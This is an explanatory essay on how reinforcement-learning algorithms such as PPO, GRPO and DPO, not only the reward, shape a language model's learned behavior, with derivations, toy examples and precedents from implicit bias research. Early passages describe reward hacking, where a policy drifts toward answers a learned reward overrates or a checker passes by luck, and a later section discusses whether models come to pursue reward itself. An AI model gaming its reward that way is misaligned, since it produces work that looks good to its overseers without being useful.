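# How much the training algorithm, rather than the reward, shapes what a language model learns

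## How training turns a reward into a changed model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training begins with pretraining, which fits the network to a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then fits it to examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning usually comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a procedure scores each answer with a number, and a training program adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

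The reward is a number given to each answer. The training algorithm is the rule that uses answers and their rewards to adjust the model's weights, and many algorithms can use the same reward. They differ in how they compare answers, how much they let the model change at once, and how strongly they keep it near its starting point. Two developers who start with the same model, prompts and reward can therefore change the weights differently. Whether those differences affect the model's final behavior depends on the details of the algorithms.

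### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. The usual notation, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, means the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

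One of the two main sources of reward is human preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models, hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 2 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of comparisons, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Reward models trained on some labelers' rankings predicted other labelers' choices only about 70% of the time, a little below the 73% rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another.

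The other source of reward is a mechanical check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a function that tests correctness, for instance by matching a final answer in mathematics, replaces the reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained only with rewards of this kind. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards depended on whether the answer was correct, tested by matching it or by running code, and whether the response followed a required format.

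Either kind of reward can differ from what its designers wanted. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish the true usefulness of an answer from the learned reward that stands in for it. Reward hacking occurs when training drives the policy toward answers that score high on the learned reward but are less useful than their scores suggest. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, because optimization favors whichever answers the reward model overrates, and the changing policy starts to write answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Known symptoms include repetitive and wordy text. A mechanical check leaves less room for such errors but does not eliminate them. For example, a program that checks only the final number gives full reward to a lucky guess at the end of faulty reasoning.

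### The policy gradient

The stated aim of training is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)$, over the answers that the policy generates. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat this as the shared objective of the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, described below. However, penalties and normalizations can change the quantity that an algorithm actually increases.

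To raise the average reward, the program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. For one prompt, the average reward is a sum over all possible answers, each contributing its probability times its reward. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the weights. Only the probabilities move, so the gradient is the sum of each answer's reward times the gradient of its probability. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because the possible answers are far too many. An identity from calculus gets around the problem: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself writes, which a program can estimate by sampling. If $R(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ and $\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over the model's answers, the gradient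 is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,R(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the product of a direction and a score. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more likely. The reward is the score, and it sets the size of the step and whether the weights move along that direction or against it. The formula does not require the derivative of the reward, so a human verdict works as well as a computer test. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier, the direction itself comes from the network and its current state.

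Using raw rewards as multipliers makes the gradient estimate noisy. If every answer to a prompt scores either 10 or 11, each sampled answer gets a strong push upward, and chance variation in which answers are sampled obscures the small difference in reward. Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the typical reward for that prompt, reduces this noise without changing the expected gradient. The subtraction adds a term equal to $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and by the same identity, that average equals the sum of the gradients of all the answers' probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the extra term vanishes. This argument holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and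 those with a negative advantage less likely.

A common baseline is the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. This slightly violates the condition that a baseline not depend on the answer being scored, because each answer's own reward is part of the mean. With $G$ answers, including it multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which shortens the step without changing its direction. RLOO avoids this scaling by comparing each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others.

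### A step worked by hand

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one math problem and two are correct. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting this mean from each reward gives correct answers an advantage of 0.75 and wrong answers −0.25. The advantages sum to zero because the two correct answers total 1.5 and the six wrong ones total −1.5.

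The update can be illustrated with a toy policy that can give only these eight answers. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. Each answer starts at 12.5%. A step of size 1 along the averaged gradient raises the score of each correct answer by 0.75/8, about 0.094, and lowers the score of each wrong answer by 0.25/8, about 0.031. Each correct answer then has a probability of 13.7% and each wrong one 12.1%, which raises the average reward from 0.25 to about 0.274.

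In this example, the raw rewards of 1 and 0 produce exactly the same update as the mean-subtracted advantages. A reward of 0 does not directly lower a wrong answer's probability, but wrong answers become less likely as correct ones become more likely. The two updates match because the sample happens to contain every answer in proportion to its probability. Real samples are uneven. If a policy could write many different correct answers and all eight samples were correct, raw rewards would still raise the probability of those eight at the expense of correct answers that were not sampled. The mean-subtracted advantages would all be zero, so the policy would not change.

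In a real network, all answers depend on the same weights rather than having separate scores, so making one correct solution more likely also changes the probability of other texts, on this prompt and on others. Both correct answers receive 0.75, regardless of how they reached the result.

### One training step in full

In practice, training adds other operations to the policy gradient, and the designer has a choice to make in each. This section presents them in the order used in GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems.

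**Sampling.** The program stores a copy of the current policy, called the "old" policy, and draws a group of answers from it for each prompt in a batch. The designer picks the prompts, the group size and the randomness of the sampling. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question. Some designers also discard prompts. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a prompt only if its group contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer, because when all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

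**Scoring.** A reward model or a checker assigns a reward to each answer, using criteria the designer chooses. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewarded only correctness, on the ground that format rewards can hinder exploration.

**Advantages.** GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in the answer the same advantage. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) writes GRPO's own objective with only the mean subtraction, so a reader can't tell from an algorithm's name alone which formula a paper's experiments used. PPO trains a separate value model to predict the reward still to come from each point in the answer, which gives each token a different baseline.

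When a program makes several updates from one batch of answers, the policy after the first update is no longer the one that generated them. The program corrects for this by computing a **probability ratio** for each token, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It then multiplies the advantage by this ratio, so a token that is 1.1 times as likely under the current policy counts 1.1 times as much. Before the first update, every ratio equals 1. The designer chooses the number of updates per batch, and *DeepSeekMath* used only one.

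**Clipping.** Large ratios make the estimate erratic, and repeated updates on one batch can carry the policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to replace the product of ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$ with

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage adds to the gradient until its probability reaches 0.12. With a negative advantage it does so until the probability falls to 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays in place and can pull it back. The clip sets no hard bound, since updates driven by other tokens may still carry a probability past the limit. The designer chooses $\epsilon$, and DAPO uses separate values for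 the upper and lower limits. Where each batch gets a single update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratios are all 1 and the clip never acts.

Schulman and colleagues first tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result on each task. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.74 with the best setting of an alternative that penalized distance from the old policy, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. These results explain why PPO caught on, but they are weak evidence about language models because the networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

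**The KL penalty.** Most recipes for learning from human preferences also penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. A weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty typically compares it with the model from the start of the run.

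InstructGPT's developers subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token, before computing advantages, to limit over-optimization of the reward model. GRPO instead keeps the penalty out of the advantages and adds it to the training objective as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, while *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the penalty to encourage exploration. Designers can also replace the reference model during training. *DeepSeekMath* did this in an iterative version, making the current policy the new reference at the start of each round.

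**Averaging over tokens.** The program must now combine each token's term into one number. GRPO averages within each answer and then across the group, so short and long answers get equal weight. DAPO divides the sum by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token gets equal weight. Dr. GRPO drops the division by answer length.

The program computes the gradient of the combined number and passes it to the parameter optimizer, a lower-level rule that changes the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the weight's next step. The designer picks the rule and the learning rate, which was one millionth in *DeepSeekMath*. The program then samples new answers and repeats the process.

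### REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and DPO

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the policy gradient with little added. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) defines it as sampling complete answers, weighting the gradient of each answer's log probability by its return, and updating the model. The basic method has no probability ratio or clipping. Versions for language models add a baseline.

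Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds the ratio and the clip, which let it use one batch for several updates. It usually also learns a value model for its baseline. When learning from human preferences, PPO uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and compute. It also has to learn to predict rewards at every token, even though the only score arrives at the end.

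Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's ratio and clip but removes the value model. It uses the mean reward of the whole group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. Shen and colleagues point out that RLOO and several other methods also do without a value model, and that GRPO differs from them by dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

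Direct preference optimization (DPO) is outside this family. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same aim, high reward with a KL penalty, and derives a loss that can be computed on a fixed set of answer pairs in which people have marked the better one. Training doesn't sample answers from the model or fit a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's. Pairs that this implicit reward puts in the wrong order get the most weight. A version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

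According to Lambert, policy-gradient algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and restrain updates, and the largest factor in the success of reinforcement learning is the data. That last judgment is about how well training works, so it doesn't settle whether two equally successful runs produce models that behave alike.

The methods also differ in where the answers come from. Training is on-policy when the current policy generates the answers, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as an earlier version of the model or a stored dataset. REINFORCE is on-policy. PPO and GRPO are on-policy at the first update of each batch and become slightly more off-policy with each further update. DPO on a fixed dataset is off-policy throughout.

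*DeepSeekMath* reports a small test of this difference on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Two training runs used the same rule for correctness, reinforcing correct answers equally and ignoring wrong ones. The first run used answers sampled from the starting model, while the second used answers sampled from the model as it changed. Their accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was similar early on, when the second run's model still resembled the starting model, but the second run later pulled clearly ahead.

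## What it means for an algorithm, and not the reward, to shape the result

The two *DeepSeekMath* runs used the same rule to judge correctness but ended with different accuracies. A difference like this can arise in several ways, and discussions often conflate three separate claims.

One claim is that an algorithm can change the effective objective, so that its updates increase something other than the average reward. A KL penalty does this explicitly by subtracting a term that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. GRPO does it less visibly when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this division makes the updates increase the arcsine of the square root of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. The same policy maximizes both quantities on a single prompt, but different policies can maximize them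 across many prompts, because a weight change that helps on some prompts may hurt on others.

Another claim is that an algorithm can select among policies with equal reward. Suppose one policy always solves equations by algebra and another always tries numbers until one fits. If both always reach the correct answer, a checker that grades only the final answer gives them the same perfect score. If the update rule tends to produce one rather than the other, it has an implicit bias.

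An algorithm can also change the path training takes. Two algorithms may eventually lead to the same policy but pass through different policies along the way, and developers release whatever policy they have when training stops.

In principle, longer training would distinguish these three effects. A difference in path shrinks as the two runs approach their common end point, while a difference in effective objective persists and often shows up in the average reward. If the policies still differ when both earn the highest possible reward, the algorithms have led to different policies among those that maximize it. More training can therefore fix a result the developer dislikes if it comes from a difference in path, but not if it comes from either of the other effects.

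### The argument from underdetermination

Many policies earn the same reward, and training ends before it reaches an optimum. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which policy training produces. Other factors must contribute, and the algorithm could be one of them.

Many policies earn the same reward when the reward is a mechanical check. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, points out that a vast number of texts can lead to the same correct answer, and that a checker scores them all alike. Texts with the same score can still differ in ways that users care about. Xu cites experiments by Fu and colleagues in which training for reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all the user's stated constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The reward covered only correctness, so a correct answer that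 ignored the constraints earned as much as one that followed them.

Exact ties are rarer with a learned reward model, which can give every answer a slightly different score. But training assigns no reward on prompts outside the training set, so two policies can match on every training prompt and differ on what users later ask. A KL penalty, which is part of the algorithm rather than the reward, breaks the ties on training prompts because for each prompt only one distribution over answers maximizes reward minus penalty.

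The premise that training stops early is also sound. A policy that computes probabilities by exponentiating scores never gives any answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and its gradient shrinks as probabilities approach those values. In practice, developers stop when the budget runs out or when benchmark scores level off. The premise is weak for easy tasks, where the policy ends up succeeding on nearly every prompt. The argument still holds there, because either ties or early stopping is enough to leave the outcome open.

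These premises show only that an algorithm can matter, though, not whether it does or how much. The starting model, the prompts, the network's architecture and chance could all determine what the reward does not. Xu notes that random sampling and noisy gradient updates constantly disturb training and contribute to variation between runs. Both premises would still be true if every algorithm in use led from a given starting model to the same policy, and the choice of algorithm would then make no difference.

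### Precedents in supervised learning

In some simple cases of supervised learning, researchers have worked out exactly what the algorithm contributes. The algorithm in these cases is the parameter optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, so they do not cover a choice like the one between PPO and GRPO. But the problem has a similar structure, because many solutions fit the training data perfectly and the optimizer determines which one training reaches.

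*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the algorithm's effect with a data set of one example. The input is (1, 2), the target is 1, and the model predicts $w_1 + 2w_2$. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ has zero error. Gradient descent ends at the point on this line closest to its starting point, because every gradient is a multiple of the input and the weights can only move in that direction. From a start of (1, 1), it reaches (0.6, 0.2).

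Mirror descent generalizes gradient descent by replacing ordinary distance with another measure of how far the weights have moved. In a version based on entropy, each step multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem implies that this version moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.25). Gradient descent's solution also fits the training example exactly, but for a new input of (1, 0) it predicts 0.6, while the entropy version's solution predicts 0.5.

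The best-known precedent, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), studies a linear classifier, which uses the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$, to choose between two classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The paper assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The logistic loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,w^\top x$ is positive if the classification is correct. Once every example is classified correctly, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it, and the weights grow without limit during training. Only their direction affects the classifications, and the loss approaches zero as the weights grow along any direction that separates the classes.

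Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent, from any starting point and with a small enough step size, converges to one particular direction:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{w(t)}{\lVert w(t)\rVert}=\frac{\hat w}{\lVert \hat w\rVert},\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_{w}\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n w^\top x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } n$$

This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The result depends on the exponential tail of the loss. An example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, so as the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to outweigh the others and determine the direction of the weights. The loss has no explicit term for maximizing the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the maximum margin has the same role here as the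 minimum norm has in linear regression, because it identifies one solution among infinitely many with zero training error.

A different training algorithm can find a different separator on the same data. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes the margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose the only training example is a positive one at (1, 2). Gradient descent then converges to the direction (1, 2), while coordinate descent converges to (0, 1) and ignores the first input. The first classifier labels a new point at (3, −1) positive, and the second labels it negative.

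Training converges to the maximum margin very slowly. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, but for almost all data sets the distance from the limiting direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. A proof of where an algorithm ends up can therefore be a poor guide to the model we have when training stops.

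These theorems cover linear models, and extensions to deep networks are partial. *Position* (2026) describes work by Lyu and Li that extends the maximum-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also observed margins growing in small image classifiers after the training error had reached zero. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias.

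Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they produce. In one experiment, they trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, with the pixels rearranged differently in each. They compared SGD, Shampoo and a variant of Adam, starting all three from identical weights in each of ten trials. Shampoo takes some account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Networks trained with it forgot less of the earlier tasks, so they had the best average accuracy at the end. They also represented the images in fewer dimensions.

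In another experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it retained some ability on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues use these examples to illustrate a position, and small digit classifiers are weak evidence about language models. But the ten-trial comparison held the starting weights and the tasks fixed, so neither can explain the difference in forgetting.

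### Whether the starting model settles the outcome

The main objection to the underdetermination argument is that the starting model and the data determine nearly everything that the reward leaves open. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes. If a pretrained model solves equations by algebra nine times out of ten, any algorithm will have mostly algebraic solutions to reinforce. Gunasekar and colleagues' result for gradient descent seems to support this view. In linear regression, the end point depends only on the data and the starting weights, not on step size or batch size. Momentum also makes no difference if the weights start at zero.

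The best reply to this objection is that "closest to the starting point" has no definite meaning without a measure of distance, which the algorithm supplies. In the one-example problem, gradient descent and entropy-based mirror descent went from the same start to different solutions. But the same problem also supports the objection. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), it ends at (0.2, 0.4), which is four times as far from its original solution of (0.6, 0.2) as the mirror-descent solution is. This change of start therefore mattered more than the change of algorithm. In separable classification, by contrast, the starting point has no effect on the limiting direction of gradient descent, but switching to coordinate descent changes it.

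The relative importance of the algorithm and the starting model depends on the problem. A pretrained language model already has strong tendencies, and reinforcement learning often keeps it fairly close to where it began, so the starting model's share is likely to be large. To measure the algorithm's share, an experimenter can fix the starting model, prompts and reward, and change only the algorithm. They can then compare the resulting difference with the difference between two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds. If changing the algorithm makes no more difference than changing the seed, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the algorithm.

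### Whether a change of algorithm is a change of reward

Another objection is that the line between algorithm and reward is partly a matter of convention. For instance, InstructGPT's training and GRPO apply the KL penalty at different points, and two people who agree on every detail of both systems could still disagree about whether the penalty is part of the reward.

Many other algorithmic choices can be rewritten in a similar way. According to the lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), one can find the potential that a given descent algorithm implicitly minimizes. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent's tendency to find solutions near its starting point is equivalent to adding a vanishingly small penalty on distance from that point. Pascanu and colleagues raise a related objection to their own position, which is that changing the model's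 parameterization could achieve whatever changing the optimizer achieves. Their example is a method that replaces each weight with a power of another number, so that weights near zero hardly move and many weights can be removed from the trained network. They argue that an optimizer can produce the same behavior in an unmodified network by scaling each weight's update according to the weight's current size.

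These equivalences show that the division between algorithm and reward is partly conventional, but rewriting an algorithm as a reward usually requires a reward that depends on more than the prompt and the answer. With GRPO's normalization, for example, a correct answer with a reward of 1 receives an advantage of about 1.73 if two of the eight answers in its group are correct, and about 0.58 if six are. A reward that reproduced this would have to depend on the other answers in the group, and therefore on how good the policy currently is. The KL penalty also changes with the policy.

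The effects of some algorithms are also hard to rewrite as a penalty on the loss. Natural gradient descent rescales each step according to the current weights, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that its end point can depend on the step size. When it does, no single measure of distance from the start identifies the solution. Pascanu and colleagues likewise argue that an ordinary penalty added to the loss could not reproduce their weight-scaling example exactly.

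Distinguishing the algorithm from the reward is useful in practice, even where the line between them is a matter of convention. If a developer keeps the same checker but replaces PPO with GRPO, an auditor who inspects only the checker's code will not find the cause of any resulting change. Pascanu and colleagues add that developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually can't redesign its architecture but can still choose how to train it.

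### "Reward is enough" and "Reward is not the optimization target"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that the single goal of maximizing reward is enough to explain why an agent would develop intelligence and the abilities that go with it. A squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to identify nuts, memory to find the ones it has hidden, and some social intelligence to protect them from thieves. In a rich enough environment, even maximizing a reward for collecting round pebbles might require navigation, tool use and persuading people to help.

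The reward-is-enough hypothesis covers only the abilities an agent needs to earn high reward, and Silver and colleagues call it agnostic to the nature of the agent. Two equally well-fed squirrels can differ in everything that doesn't affect their food supply, so the hypothesis is compatible with an algorithm favoring some equally rewarded policies over others. Silver and colleagues also accept that how quickly and how fully abilities emerge will depend on the learning algorithm and its inductive biases. They acknowledge that a reward chosen for the purpose could in principle induce any behavior, but their claim is much stronger, that any of many simple rewards will give rise to intelligence without being designed to do so.

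The slogan "reward is not the optimization target" comes from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, who in 2022 made two claims about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The first is that the agents they train will not come to value reward as their primary goal. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His second claim is that reward in training reinforces the computations that led to it and is not a measure of how good an outcome is.

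Turner's second claim fits the policy gradient, in which the reward only multiplies a direction that comes from the network and its current state. On this account, what a model learns from a reward depends on what the network was computing when it produced the rewarded answer. The starting model and the sampled answers therefore have a large influence, while the algorithm's influence is less clear. Turner holds that the account applies to any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates, but allows that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to value reward itself. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely in language models, partly because pretraining teaches them what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

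Others dispute how widely the slogan applies. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is over which algorithms are typical. A system that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward each time it acts is aiming at reward directly. A policy trained with REINFORCE or PPO may only repeat the kinds of behavior that training reinforced. If so, the algorithm affects whether a system pursues reward at all, which is a larger effect than any difference this argument could establish between PPO and GRPO.

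### The Policy Cliff

When two or more actions tie for best, a tiny change in the reward can produce a large change in the optimal policy. Xu proves this by treating reinforcement learning as a map from each reward function to an optimal policy for it. The optimal policy changes continuously with the reward when every situation has a single best action and still has one after small changes in the reward.

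Suppose a prompt has exactly two correct solutions, each with a reward of 1, and the policy writes each half the time. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.001 to one of them, the only optimal policy is to write that solution every time. The bonus raises the highest attainable average reward by 0.001 but moves half of the probability. In general, if an optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over $m$ tied actions, an arbitrarily small change in reward can move $(m-1)/m$ of it, or 90% with ten tied actions. Such ties are common when the reward depends only on success or failure.

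An entropy bonus removes the jump. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the bonus, the optimal policy in the two-solution example gives each solution a probability proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, where $R$ is its reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra 0.001 of reward raises the favored solution's probability only from 50% to 50.25%. However, the policy also keeps some probability on worse answers. Xu notes that a KL penalty also breaks ties, because it favors the optimal policy closest to the reference model.

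Xu also tested sensitivity to the reward in a 72-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Separate reward models scored prompts about safety, human values and general tasks. Two training runs used the same data and differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, but their results differed substantially on a range of safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. These results are consistent with the theory but don't establish it. Xu describes only one model for each condition, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the differences.

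The theorem compares optimal policies, and training may stop far from any of them. Consider a toy policy with one adjustable score for each of the two solutions, updated with exact gradients and a step size of 1. The favored solution would take about 6,600 steps to go from 50% to 90% with the bonus of 0.001, but only seven with a bonus of 1. In real training, sampling noise could easily outweigh the smaller bonus over that many steps, and Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the dynamics of practical algorithms. Noise could also outweigh pressures that come from the algorithm, since a rule that gives consistently larger updates to one of two tied solutions can act like a small bonus for it, even though the checker scores both the same.

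## Which of several equally rewarded strategies survives

When two answers earn the same reward, the ordinary policy gradient gives the larger update to the one the policy already produces more often, so that answer's lead grows. Other update rules preserve the lead or erase it. A policy with only three possible answers is enough to show all three outcomes.

### Two correct answers and one wrong one

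Suppose answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The policy starts by writing A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. As in the earlier toy policies, every answer has its own adjustable score, $z$. Training follows the exact gradient in steps so small that they form a continuous flow. Each score then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

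where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. The average is 0.8 at the start, so A's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while C's falls at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A and B have the same advantage, 0.2, but A's score rises three times as fast because A is three times as likely. B's score rises too slowly even to maintain its probability, which slips at a rate of 0.0016 while A's grows at 0.0432.

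Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that the ratio between two equally good options keeps growing whenever one starts ahead and some other option earns less. Their proof follows the quantity $e^{-z_i}$, which changes at the rate $-(r_i-\bar r)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all answers. The answer's own probability has dropped out. The quantity therefore changes equally fast for A and B, and the difference between them stays fixed. Only differences between scores affect the policy, so each starting score can be the logarithm of the starting probability, which gives

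$$e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}=\frac{1}{0.2}-\frac{1}{0.6}=\frac{10}{3}$$

The three rates of change also add up to zero, so the product of the three exponentiated scores stays at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. This product and the constant difference of 3.33 between the reciprocals of B's and A's exponentiated scores determine the whole policy for any given probability of C. When C's probability has fallen to 1%, the exponentiated scores are about 2.827 for A, 0.271 for B and 0.031 for C, so A holds 2.827/3.099, or 91.2%, of the probability on correct answers.

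| Probability of C | A's share of the correct probability, ordinary gradient | A's share, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 75.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 79.7% | 75% |
| 1% | 91.2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 96.9% | 75% |

In the limit, A's probability approaches 1. The fixed difference keeps B's exponentiated score below 0.3, so C's probability can approach zero only if A's exponentiated score grows without bound. But B's probability falls slowly. It takes about 5,500 units of time to reach 1%, while C's takes about 57. A policy that has almost stopped making mistakes can therefore still write B fairly often.

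### The natural policy gradient and the replicator equation

The natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by how much it changes the scores. In the three-answer example, this cancels the factor $\pi_i$. The ordinary gradient moves each score at the rate $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, and the natural gradient moves it at $r_i-\bar r$, up to a shift common to all scores (Hwang and Hwang, 2026, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*). The scores of A and B now both rise at 0.2, so A stays exactly three times as likely as B, and the policy ends at 75% A and 25% B.

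People often confuse the ordinary flow with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory and describes how types with different fitness spread through a population:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The replicator equation has the same right-hand side as the ordinary gradient, but it gives the change in an answer's probability rather than its score. At the start of the example, it raises the probabilities of A and B by 0.12 and 0.04 per unit of time. Both rates are 20% of the current probability, so the ratio between A and B stays the same. The ordinary gradient raises the scores at these same rates, and exponentiation turns the unequal changes in score into unequal percentage changes in probability. The natural policy gradient, unlike the ordinary one, reproduces the replicator equation on softmax scores, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows.

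The preserved ratio is an instance of a more general result. According to *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024), when several policies are optimal, the natural-gradient flow converges to the one closest to the initial policy, where distance for a single prompt is the KL divergence. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, found that a related method is biased toward optimal policies that spread their probability widely, even without a bonus for doing so. The two results agree when training starts from a policy that gives all actions equal probability, because the closest optimal policy is then also the most even one, but a pretrained language model starts far from equal probabilities.

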